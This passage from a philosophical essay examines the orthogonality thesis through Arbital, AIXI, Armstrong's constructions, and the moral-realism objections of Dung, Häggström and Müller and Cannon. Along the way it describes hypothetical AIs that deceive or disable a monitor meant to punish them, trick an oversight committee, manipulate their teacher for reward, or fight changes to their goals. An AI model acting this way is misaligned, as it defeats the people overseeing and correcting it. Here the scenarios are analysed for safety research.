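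The argument for catastrophe requires only that a highly intelligent agent could have some harmful goal, which is a weaker claim than the full orthogonality thesis. Suppose every superintelligence must end up wanting only more digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis would be false, since high intelligence would be compatible with only one goal, but premise 4 would be close to certain for any superintelligent agent that people built.

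## Testing whether such agents are possible

A defender of the orthogonality thesis needs one example to show that a superintelligence could want only paperclips. Nobody has one, so the positive case consists of arguments that such an agent could exist. Some of these arguments support only the claim that such an agent is logically consistent, while others support the stronger claim that people could build one. Most also rely at some step on modeling an agent as a planner with a goal attached, which may be wrong for a trained network.

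### So many minds, so many beliefs

The oldest argument is that there are so many possible minds that some of them must want paperclips. Arbital lists it first, in an order that runs roughly from the earliest and weakest arguments to the latest and strongest. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* addresses the argument to people who think of AIs as a single foreign tribe and ask what its customs are. AIs could have many different kinds of minds, so the answer to most such questions depends on which mind you mean.

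A commenter under the Arbital page on orthogonality compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers". No whole number has two, even though there are infinitely many of them. A theorem about intelligence could likewise rule out some goals in every capable mind.

The argument supports only the ultraweak form of the thesis, because it would equally prove that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky defends it in the comments by saying that he meant it to disrupt a habit of thought, and that later arguments have to complete the case.

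To get further, a defender needs to show how wanting paperclips differs from believing that 2 + 2 = 5. The common argument that every preference has some cause inside the mind, so a mind with different causes would have a different preference, fails to show this. Every belief has a cause too, so the same argument applies equally well to mistaken beliefs about arithmetic.

A better attempt starts from what beliefs and preferences do. A builder who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 orders two pairs of steel beams for a roof that needs five. The roof ends up one beam short, and the same mistake will spoil his calculations of wages, time and fuel. Caring only about paperclips wouldn't cause a builder to make any false predictions. Arbital argues that there are no preferences among the quarks, so we can change how a mind ranks actions without changing how it predicts quarks. This distinguishes unusual preferences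 from errors in arithmetic, but it doesn't yet show that a mind with such preferences could plan well.

### The hired planner

The aliens who pay for paperclips supply the missing part. Their offer does more than illustrate the strong form of the thesis, because it also contains an argument for it:

1. A capable mind could work out how to make a great many paperclips if someone paid it enough.
2. To do so, it would have to answer two factual questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce a large number.
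3. The answers don't depend on why anyone is asking.
4. So another agent could answer the same questions equally well and carry out the best policy because it wants paperclips.

If all four steps hold, the unpaid agent needs only abilities that the paid one has. The same argument doesn't work for false arithmetic. The aliens could pay us to say that 2 + 2 = 5, but we couldn't plan well while relying on it, however much they paid.

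One objection is that the unpaid agent has no curiosity, so it would never study electromagnetism, and more inquisitive minds would overtake it. Arbital replies that anyone who makes this objection has found a policy, "study electromagnetism first", that leads to more paperclips. An agent at least as good as the objector at comparing policies would find it too.

The reply is convincing for electromagnetism, whose uses we already know, but less so for research whose uses nobody can foresee. An agent also has to decide which experiments to run and which questions deserve its computing time, and Arbital acknowledges that this requires some kind of ordering. It appeals to instrumental convergence, arguing that agents with many different goals would find the same research worthwhile. A sceptic can still doubt that calculating what leads to more paperclips would pick out the right questions as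 well as curiosity does.

For example, a program might spend a month managing a workshop that makes paperclips and surgical needles. It predicts how many boxes of each product the workshop would make under each of three policies.

| Policy | Predicted result | Expected paperclips | Expected needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present machines | 100 paperclips and 60 needles | 100 | 60 |
| Rebuild the machines | 20 needles, with an even chance of 260 paperclips or none | 130 | 20 |
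| Retrain the staff | 60 paperclips and 90 needles | 60 | 90 |

The program rebuilds the machines if its utility function counts paperclips and retrains the staff if it counts needles. In both cases it uses the same predictions and the same search, which goes through the three rows and keeps the one with the highest score.

However, this program is given its predictions at the start. As *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out, classical decision theory assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values, so an example built on that theory can't be evidence that the two are independent.

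Suppose instead that the program has to learn, and has time to investigate only one policy a month. The paperclip planner will study machines, because a better forecast of the rebuilding could lead to many more paperclips. The needle planner will study how to teach staff. After five years they will know different things because they had different goals, and a programmer who swaps their utility functions will get two planners that are badly informed about how to achieve their new goals.

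That limits how far we can change an agent's goal without affecting its intelligence. But the thesis requires only that a planner built to make paperclips from the start could become as capable as one built to make needles, not that anyone could swap their goals. Each planner here has the knowledge it needs for its own goal.

### AIXI's decision rule

The workshop program is too simple to count as intelligent. At the other extreme is AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent that no computer could run. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its whole decision rule in one line:

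$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

At each step $k$, AIXI takes an action $a_k$ and then receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, its reward. It stops after step $m$. AIXI has no information about its world at the start, so it considers every program $q$ that could be producing its inputs when run on a universal computer $T$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which favours simple worlds. AIXI drops any program whose output doesn't match the inputs so far. The alternating maximums and sums work like a chess program's search, except that AIXI averages over the possible observations and rewards instead of assuming the worst ones.

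Suppose AIXI is at its last step and only two programs fit its experience, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so it treats the shorter as eight times as likely. Both predict a reward of 0.5 for waiting. For pulling a lever, the shorter predicts 0 and the longer predicts 9. The expected reward for pulling the lever is therefore (8 × 0 + 1 × 9)/9 = 1, which is more than the 0.5 for waiting, so AIXI pulls it.

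The reward appears in only one part of the rule, the square brackets. Everything to the right of them is prediction, and the maximums and sums to the left are search. Armstrong uses this to argue that an agent of the highest intelligence can have any measurable goal, because AIXI will pursue a goal if we send it a reward whenever that goal is met.

In his 2012 draft, Armstrong made the broader claim that the method worked for any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only what comes in through its reward channel and can't have a utility function over the state of the world. Armstrong thanked the commenter, and the published version mentions reward signals instead.

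Whether we reward AIXI for making paperclips or needles, its final goal is reward, and making them is how it earns that reward. Like the hired planner, AIXI has one final goal and can do many jobs. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening its teacher among the things AIXI might do to get more reward.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, supply what Armstrong's argument lacked. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ over the agent's entire history of actions and inputs:

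$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $e$ is whatever the agent perceives. The agent does not need to receive a reward from outside. The same mathematics covers an agent whose final goal is to see as much blue as possible and one whose final goal is to be surprised.

Wyeth and Hutter need $u$ to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can't make a large difference to the score. In their example of what goes wrong without continuity, an agent scores $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. It gets 0 for pressing at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always improves the score, but never pressing scores 0, so there is no best policy. This exception doesn't weaken the thesis much, since an agent that pressed the button at step 100 would still do very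 well.

The larger restriction is that $u$ still depends on the agent's inputs, as with AIXI-tl and the diamonds, so a good enough picture of paperclips would score as highly as real ones. Armstrong's other ideal agent may avoid this. He imagines a computer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics, calculates the future, and advises an obedient agent inside. This computer predicts the world rather than just a camera's view of it, so it could count actual paperclips. But somebody would have to tell it which arrangements of matter are paperclips, and Armstrong sets that problem aside in a footnote.

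### How much AIXI proves

AIXI is incomputable. A computer could make guesses about AIXI's next action that eventually settled on the right answer, but it could never be sure they had. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI-tl, which Hutter argues is more intelligent than any other agent with program length at most $l$ and computing time at most $t$. Its own computing time is on the order of $t \times 2^{l}$. If $l$ is only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly $10^{30}$ times $t$.

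Researchers have run much cruder approximations of AIXI. One, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter emphasises that the same agent learned them all. So working software can plan for different rewards, though this agent was far from superintelligent.

Armstrong also calls AIXI the theoretically best agent, "up to a finite constant". Leike and Hutter cast doubt on that in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and some choices of language make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI was also supposed to be special because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that, across all computable environments, this is true of every policy, including doing nothing. According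 to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), making the agent explore more can reduce the problem.

A poor choice of language could make AIXI stupid, but that isn't a reason to think that intelligence is compatible with only some goals. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI does have a subtler bias about goals, because it initially treats simple reward functions as exponentially more likely than complicated ones. If one rule for handing out rewards takes 50 more bits to describe than another, AIXI initially gives the longer rule a weight about $10^{15}$ times smaller, so it will usually need more evidence to learn that rule. Wyeth and Hutter's version doesn't have to guess its utility function, which is part of the agent.

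Another difficulty is that the standard measure of intelligence in this field counts an agent's interest in reward as part of its intelligence. It averages the reward an agent collects over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. An equally good planner that wants to see blue would get a low score because it would ignore the rewards unless they helped it see blue. Bostrom's definition of intelligence, skill at prediction and planning for whatever end, doesn't depend on whether the agent wants reward.

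With these qualifications, AIXI and its relatives are good evidence for the weak form if "possible" means that we can describe, without contradiction, a supremely capable agent with any of a vast range of goals about its inputs. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano calls the case of agents with unlimited computing power the only robust argument for orthogonality, but adds that it isn't evidence about efficiency. Arbital answers that there is no known reason why some goals would remain possible in agents of realistic size and others would not. That puts the burden of proof on critics, but it is weaker support than a construction of such agents would be.

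### An unlimited designer

Armstrong argues from ideal agents to physical ones. He imagines an agent with unlimited intelligence that wants some goal $G$ achieved in our universe, but can act here only by designing an AI that our universe could run. The agent would look for the design that achieved $G$ best. If it succeeded, that AI could exist, even though its designer couldn't. Similarly, a child could make the perfect move in a chess game, even though no physical computer could find it by examining every possible game.

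An unlimited designer can find an intelligent agent with goal $G$ only if one is physically possible. If every physically possible agent with that goal were stupid, the designer could only choose the least stupid. The thought experiment therefore adds little evidence that an intelligent one is possible. It does remove the objection that no person could ever discover the right design, since this is irrelevant to whether the agent is physically possible.

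A second gap is that the designer wants $G$ achieved but doesn't care whether the AI wants $G$. If $G$ is making paperclips, the best design might be an AI worker that loves praise and a device that praises it for each paperclip. By Armstrong's informal test, the worker and the device together have the goal of making paperclips, but the worker itself pursues praise.

Armstrong then reverses the argument. Anyone who denies the thesis must think that there is some goal $G$ for which all of the following are true:

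1. No efficient algorithm with goal $G$ can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal $G$ and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with ample resources and a strong motive to achieve $G$ itself could not do so.
5. The same is true of every possible alien society.
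6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue $G$.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

He calls these seven "extraordinarily strong claims", but he also says that the later ones follow from the first, so their improbabilities are not separate. A critic who already believes that most goals are self-defeating in some hidden way, like the goal of proving one's own future Gödel sentence, makes no further concession by accepting the rest. The list is most useful for finding counterexamples, since if any of the later claims is false, so is the first.

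Armstrong thinks the fourth claim is the least believable, given what we know about human nature. People have devoted enormous labour to building pyramids, and with a strong enough motive they would presumably do the same for paperclips. In a footnote to the third claim, he suggests that the motive could be a threat from a truthful and powerful being to destroy everyone who fails. But by the standard of Armstrong's own example of the man with a gun to his head, paperclips would be only an instrumental goal for a society that wants to survive such a threat. A society would probably keep few goals for centuries after the threat had gone.

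The sixth and seventh claims are about learning. Just one training method that produces a capable agent with goal $G$ would refute the sixth, which makes denying the thesis look rash. But an agent can be good at achieving $G$ without wanting it, as with Ngo's insects.

### Human-level AI

Even if the arguments so far succeed, they don't show what people can build. Armstrong takes up that question starting with human-level intelligence, where humans are a working example. He opens his paper with scientists who differed widely in their morals. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, Wernher von Braun was amoral, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski became a murderer. These examples show that great intelligence is compatible with very different characters, at least among humans. They can't show that intelligence and ethics are uncorrelated, because Armstrong chose them.

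Armstrong's main argument is that if any human has had a goal, we could build an AI with a similar one. Those humans include saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants" and people who enjoyed public executions. If we can build an AI by digitally copying a particular brain, the conclusion follows immediately. It doesn't matter how the brain stores its goals, because we copy the skill and the goals together. This makes it his best argument for systems with learned goals.

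But the copy would also inherit everything else the person wanted. Someone who loved paperclips presumably also wanted food, sleep and company. Copying therefore supports the possibility of agents with a wide range of human mixtures of goals, but not agents with the single-minded goals that usually appear in discussions of the thesis.

Armstrong proposes several ways to go further. One is to reward a copied saint for ever saintlier behaviour. Another is to operate on a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits this is speculative. The surgeon would need to find a part of the mind that holds only the goal, but the worker's concern for lives may be spread through her knowledge of disease, her sympathy and her sense of what is urgent. Armstrong chooses a worker who never meets the people she helps, which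 makes the operation easier to imagine but doesn't show whether it would work.

Another proposal, from Armstrong, is a program with two parts. One is a human-level AI whose main goal is to stay in operation. The other is a simple monitor that measures progress towards $G$ and punishes or erases the AI if there isn't enough. This method doesn't require editing the AI's goals or knowing how they are stored, so it could work on a trained network as long as the network valued something the monitor could take away.

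But this AI has a strong motive to deceive or disable a monitor that Armstrong says "need not be particularly intelligent". The program then reliably produces a good reading on the monitor, not $G$. Armstrong expects a humanlike AI to adopt the monitor's goal as its own, as some hostages do with their captors' goals in Stockholm syndrome, but this is weak evidence about a machine. The proposal works better for goals that a monitor can check easily, and Armstrong limits it to measurable ones.

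Armstrong also suggests merging agents. If a paperclip planner and a needle planner shared control of the imaginary workshop and gave each box equal weight, they would keep the present machines, because that policy scores 160 in total and each of the others scores 150. Neither planner would have chosen that policy on its own, so the pair has a new goal. Armstrong sees little reason for such a pair to be less intelligent than its members, though his evidence is that committees of two can work very well. For large networks, someone would also have to invent a negotiation procedure.

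Adding noise is the crudest method. We flip some of an agent's bits, which changes its goals and probably makes it less intelligent, and then use evolution to restore the intelligence. Armstrong expects the evolution to undo only part of the change in goals. That assumes different bits determine goals and intelligence. If the same bits determine both, restoring the intelligence may also bring back the old goals.

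He concludes from this that we could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand. His arguments make a good case for a broad range of goals, but the claim that any such goal is possible depends on the surgery, the monitor or the noise, each of which could fail.

### Superintelligent AI

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it concerns superintelligences that people could build. No superintelligence exists for us to copy, so we would have to reach one by some process, such as self-improvement, and that process might produce only agents with certain goals.

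Armstrong argues against Convergence, the view that all such processes end in a few goals. Human-level AIs could already have many different goals, and one with goal $G$ would want its successor to have $G$ too. If it suspected that its successors would drift towards morality, it would do everything it could to prevent this. For Convergence to be true, all such attempts must fail, even those by designers who foresee the drift. Armstrong adds that if designers can't give AIs the goals they intend, it is unclear why their mistakes should all lead towards the same goals. The mistakes could just as well produce AIs with a wider range of goals.

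A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggests how attempts to build such agents could all fail for the same reason. Self-improvement beyond some point may require "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that nobody can state formally, and this talent may lead any agent that has it to adopt one particular goal. If both are true, a planner with a different goal couldn't gain the talent without changing that goal. For example, the talent might include a distaste for arbitrary choices, which would rule out a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips.

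Armstrong asks why anyone would believe this, and whether it would sound plausible about "mathematical ability". The commenter answers that, among the minds we know of, those that use philosophical reasoning to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals. All of those minds are human, so the correlation may come from human nature rather than intelligence. Armstrong wanted to show that convergence is very unlikely, and the commenter replies only that this is too strong. The objection seems fair, since neither has evidence about minds above human level.

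One of Armstrong's constructions uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Armstrong connects it to a human-level AI with goal $G$. The human-level AI thinks of possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and takes whichever achieves $G$ best. Armstrong concludes that the pair is a superintelligence with goal $G$, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that an Oracle is possible.

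The human-level AI and the Oracle may together be less clever than he suggests. Suppose a plan has twenty decisions with ten options each, giving $10^{20}$ possible plans. At a million questions a second, checking them all would take about three million years. The human-level AI would have to guess which plans were worth asking about, and it might never think of the best ones. It could instead ask the Oracle for the plan that leads to the most paperclips. But the Oracle would then be searching as well as predicting, which presupposes the argument's intended conclusion that a single superintelligent searcher can serve any goal.

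Armstrong could reasonably reply that every superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions and search for better ones, whatever it wants. Someone who denies the thesis must believe that only agents with certain goals can have this skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. That would be strange for a skill as general as prediction, but less so if the skill consisted of many habits, each learned to serve one goal.

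He also suggests that a committee of human-level AIs could check a superintelligence's actions and allow only those that served $G$, though he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee. Or we could promise a kind superintelligence a great reward for pursuing $G$ for one day, switch it off that night, and begin again the next morning with a fresh copy. The copy receives the same inputs, so it should act the same way. Its own final goal never changes, and only the whole arrangement, including the people, steadily pursues $G$.

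Armstrong ends with a second list of what he says anyone who denies the thesis must accept, including that "superintelligent AIs simply cannot be controlled". That goes too far, because someone could deny the thesis by believing that no superintelligence can be cruel, and still believe that people can direct one towards any benevolent goal they like.

### Goals that come from training

We can always describe a trained system as a planner plus a goal, but the description may not correspond to anything inside it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) defines a planner $p$ as a function that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. A pair is compatible with an observed policy if

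$$p(R)=\pi$$

Usually many pairs of goal and planner are compatible with the same behaviour. Suppose we see the workshop program retrain its staff. It may be maximising needles, or minimising paperclips, since retraining also produces the fewest paperclips. Or it may be trying to maximise paperclips with a planner so faulty that it always picks the worst policy. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the general point that the pair contains strictly more information than the policy, so we can't recover the goal from behaviour unless we also know how rational the planner is.

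Armstrong's surgery requires the agent to have a separate part that holds its goal; a compatible description is not enough. The same is true of any argument that changes a utility function and leaves the rest of the agent alone. The arguments from copied brains and from different training histories don't require a separate part, because they compare whole agents. Even if goal and skill can't be separated within one network, a second network can still have a different goal and equal skill that are just as inseparable.

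Learned goals would threaten the thesis if they were always entangled with the rest of the agent's computation in the same way. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano raises a similar possibility, that there is no way to direct general-purpose behaviour towards a goal that isn't already "baked in" to that behaviour. He observes that the literal form of orthogonality almost seems to require large internal computations that are mostly independent of the agent's goals. If no efficient mind contains such computations, an agent might still have almost any goal, but some goals would take more computation to pursue than others.

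Or suppose that every system had to learn to value discovery for its own sake before training could make it highly capable. People could then train a highly capable AI that wanted both paperclips and discoveries, but not one that wanted only paperclips. The buildability claim would need an exception for every goal that leaves out discovery, unless some other method could produce agents with those goals. The weak form would still hold if such agents could exist, even if nobody could train them.

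## Testing the objection that intelligence brings moral motivation

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that an agent with enough philosophical talent would come to have moral goals. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence should be able to discover them, and perhaps nobody can really understand that killing is wrong without wanting to avoid it. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would then be impossible, because a machine intelligent enough to destroy us would understand why that is wrong and would not want to do it.

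### The argument and who rejects it

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks about them.
2. Every superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Necessarily, anyone who knows that an act is right has some motive to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would outweigh all others.
5. Therefore every superintelligence would act morally.

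Premise 1 is moral realism. Premise 3 is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that externalists reject. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of views that would force a superintelligence to be moral. He remarks that the universe would be very benign if the Tall Order were true, because the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits Häggström with the argument, though Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true.

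The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise.

| Premise | Who can deny it | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral truths exist | Moral anti-realists | Right and wrong depend on people's attitudes, or nothing is right or wrong |
| 2. Every superintelligence knows them | Moral sceptics; Bostrom, as a possibility; Dung, if knowing includes sincere judgement | Nobody can know them, or a machine can plan superbly without such knowledge |
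| 3. Knowing them motivates | Externalists | Someone can judge an act wrong and not care |
| 4. The motive wins | People who think moral motives can be defeated; Bostrom, as a possibility | Other desires can be stronger |

Realism and internalism both have plenty of support. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Dung uses the answers from specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and how we could know about it. Of these specialists, 65 per cent accept or lean towards realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. They are more evenly split on motivation, with 41 per cent for internalism and 45 per cent for externalism. The figures for philosophers in general are similar. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* reports that 41 per cent of 1,429 respondents favour internalism and 39 per cent externalism,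 and a comment under Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* puts support for realism at 62 per cent.

But the argument depends on both views. If specialists' opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 0.65 × 0.41, or 27 per cent, would hold both. Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. The survey also had no question on whether internalists accepted the strong form in premise 3, and many accept only a weaker one. The survey shows that few experts are committed to all the premises, though not whether the premises are true.

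### Weaker forms of internalism

According to conditional internalism, a person who judges an act right has a motive to do it provided that she meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximiser isn't psychologically normal, so the first version doesn't imply that it would have such a motive. Whether the second version applies depends on what "practically rational" means. If it means being good at choosing means to ends, a superintelligence qualifies and the objection can proceed. If it means responding to every good reason, we can't assume that a superintelligence qualifies.

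Many internalists also think that moral motives are defeasible, meaning that other motives can outweigh them. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at one point, and its belief that killing people is wrong gives it a motive worth a million points not to kill them. It will still kill everyone if doing so would produce a billion extra paperclips.

Even without premise 4, premises 1 to 3 would contradict the orthogonality thesis as stated. If every superintelligence must have some moral motive, none can have paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis would need an exception for every goal with no moral part. That exception would reassure few people, because a superintelligence could still care about paperclips a thousand times more than about people. Conditional internalism contradicts the thesis only if every superintelligence meets the condition. If only some do, it only makes an immoral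 superintelligence less likely.

### If Hume was wrong

If Hume is right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, an agent could know what is moral without being motivated to do it. Bostrom agrees that this view would support the orthogonality thesis, but he describes three ways the thesis could be true without it.

One reply is that other desires could override moral ones. This defends the claim that a superintelligence could do almost anything, but for the reason just given, it doesn't fully defend the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any set of final goals.

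A superintelligence might also never acquire the moral beliefs that would motivate it. A paperclip maximiser has to know what people consider wrong in order to predict how they will react to its plans, but it doesn't obviously need an opinion on whether they are right. A moral realist can reply that general reasoning extends to morality, so a machine able to discover deep mathematical truths would discover moral truths too. That would follow if reasoning led to the moral truth from every starting point. But someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 can be led into contradiction, and it isn't clear that someone who believes suffering doesn't matter can be.

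The remaining possibility is a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, so theories about what beliefs can do wouldn't apply to it. Bostrom adds the condition that its builders could make it pursue any given final goal. This possibility shows that the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false, but it gives us no new reason to believe the thesis, because the added condition is most of what the thesis claims.

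Bostrom makes a similar point about moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. An agent might plan flawlessly but lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires. He models this agent on Parfit's example of a clever man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference," who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays.

Parfit's man is an imperfect example because he cares about pain in the ordinary way once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he would pay a penny to exchange a pinprick on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday he would pay a hundred pounds to exchange them back, and on Wednesday morning another penny to replace the pinprick with agony the following Tuesday. A trader could take his money every week. If he is as clever as Bostrom supposes, he will foresee this and sign a contract on Monday that he can't cancel, but he still has to guard against his own later preferences.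 A paperclip maximiser has the same goal every day, so it is a better example of how a goal might be senseless without making the agent less effective.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung grants his opponents realism, knowable moral truths and strong internalism, and still rejects their conclusion. He starts from the claim that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might answer "What ought I to do?" better than anyone alive, but if all it wants is paperclips, its answers give it no reason to behave differently.

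Strong internalists seem to deny this, but Dung argues that their view concerns what counts as a moral judgement. He uses the standard example of an amoralist, perhaps even a professor of moral philosophy, who understands morality very well but is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promises. Some say that she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, and others that she lacks real competence with moral words.

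If a superintelligence declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist can conclude that it never made a genuine moral judgement. Dung says this is "not comforting." Defining moral judgement this way doesn't prevent the killing, just as the definition of "bachelor" doesn't stop a bachelor from marrying. It only means that we can't call him a bachelor afterwards.

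In effect, he has found that "know" means different things in premises 2 and 3. A superintelligence would plausibly know moral truths if knowing them means being able to give the right answers. But internalism applies only if the machine makes sincere moral judgements, and strong internalists hold that such judgements always come with a motive.

An opponent could answer that a superintelligence wouldn't lack any concept, so an agent without real competence in moral language isn't fully intelligent. Dung maintains that whatever the amoralist lacks has nothing to do with intelligence. This is convincing if she lacks only moral motivation, since having it wouldn't improve her predictions or plans. It is less convincing if seeing that an act is wrong is more like seeing that a cliff edge is close, because someone who feels no alarm at the edge may not have taken in the facts. Even then, the opponent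 would have to show that a machine can't be good at prediction and planning without this kind of moral perception.

Dung also considers the objection that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. He replies that human final goals may only be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. On that view, friendship, knowledge and justice are only means to staying alive, and few people would describe themselves that way. His better reply is that machines may differ from us, so intelligence and final goals could be orthogonal in AI even if they aren't in humans. The thesis is about possible agents, so it doesn't require humans to be examples.

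### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis under one reading but attack its use in arguments about risk. They reconstruct the usual argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

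They think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the claim about losing control, it means general intelligence, the kind people have and a superintelligence would have far more of. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the meaning changes, the argument is invalid. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then be true only of one part of a superintelligence's abilities.

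They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the thesis looks doubtful to them, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but threatens nobody, because its abilities are limited to the game. To become a threat, it would have to consider the world beyond the game, as people do.

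Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent Go player. People who warn about AI suppose it could work out that a bribe would help it win, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but that it would never conclude that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon ask why it would reach the other conclusions but not that one.

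### Does Häggström's reply succeed?

Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't find any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and considers it an open question how often it would. But he expects it to change that goal only in special situations, such as under a threat, because it would use its present goal to judge any replacement.

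He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, so every thought on Müller and Cannon's list is weakly accessible to it. But more intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense, as with the thought that the moon is made of green cheese.

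The argument needs only one meaning of "intelligence", contrary to the charge that it depends on two. In Müller and Cannon's example, a general gives up a battle to win the war. She takes a wider view to serve a goal that she never questions. A Go machine that robs a bank to bribe its opponent reasons the same way. Skill at prediction and planning across every situation an agent might meet is therefore a single kind of intelligence. It is broad enough to make a machine dangerous, and we can describe it without specifying the machine's goals.

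The Go machine may learn what matters without changing its behaviour. If it realises that a power cut would end the game, it has a reason to protect the power supply. But realising that other things matter more than Go gives it a reason to act differently only if it cares about what matters, or if moral knowledge can make it care.

Häggström handles the moral thoughts on the list less well. He says "killing all humans has negative utility" is false from the Go machine's perspective, because the machine takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins. But Müller and Cannon didn't mean that, and a superintelligence would know what they meant. His better answer is that the machine could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and still not care.

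Both answers assume that a moral truth can't motivate a machine that doesn't already want to be moral. Häggström recalls that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and adopt it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this was never a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admits that this answer is slightly circular. It presupposes that a superintelligence could have a fixed goal of making paperclips, which anyone who believes in the Tall Order denies.

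So he shows that the argument for risk needn't be invalid, but he doesn't refute the objection from moral truth. He treats that as a matter of uncertainty. Let $t$ be the probability that the Tall Order is true, $h$ the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI if it is true, and $r$ the risk if it is false. Then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = t\,h + (1-t)\,r$$

If $t$ is 20 per cent, $h$ is zero and $r$ is 10 per cent, the total is 8 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, though Häggström did put the risk from AI over the next hundred years near 10 per cent when he wrote.

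There is also a reason to make $h$ greater than zero. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would follow if morality required us to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. But if the Tall Order were true, we might not be able to insist on that compromise.

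Müller and Cannon's observation that people sometimes revise their goals supports only the claim that a general intelligence can do so. To contradict the orthogonality thesis, they would have to show that every general intelligence must eventually revise bad goals into good ones. Showing that most would do so might greatly reduce the risk, but it would not contradict the thesis.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

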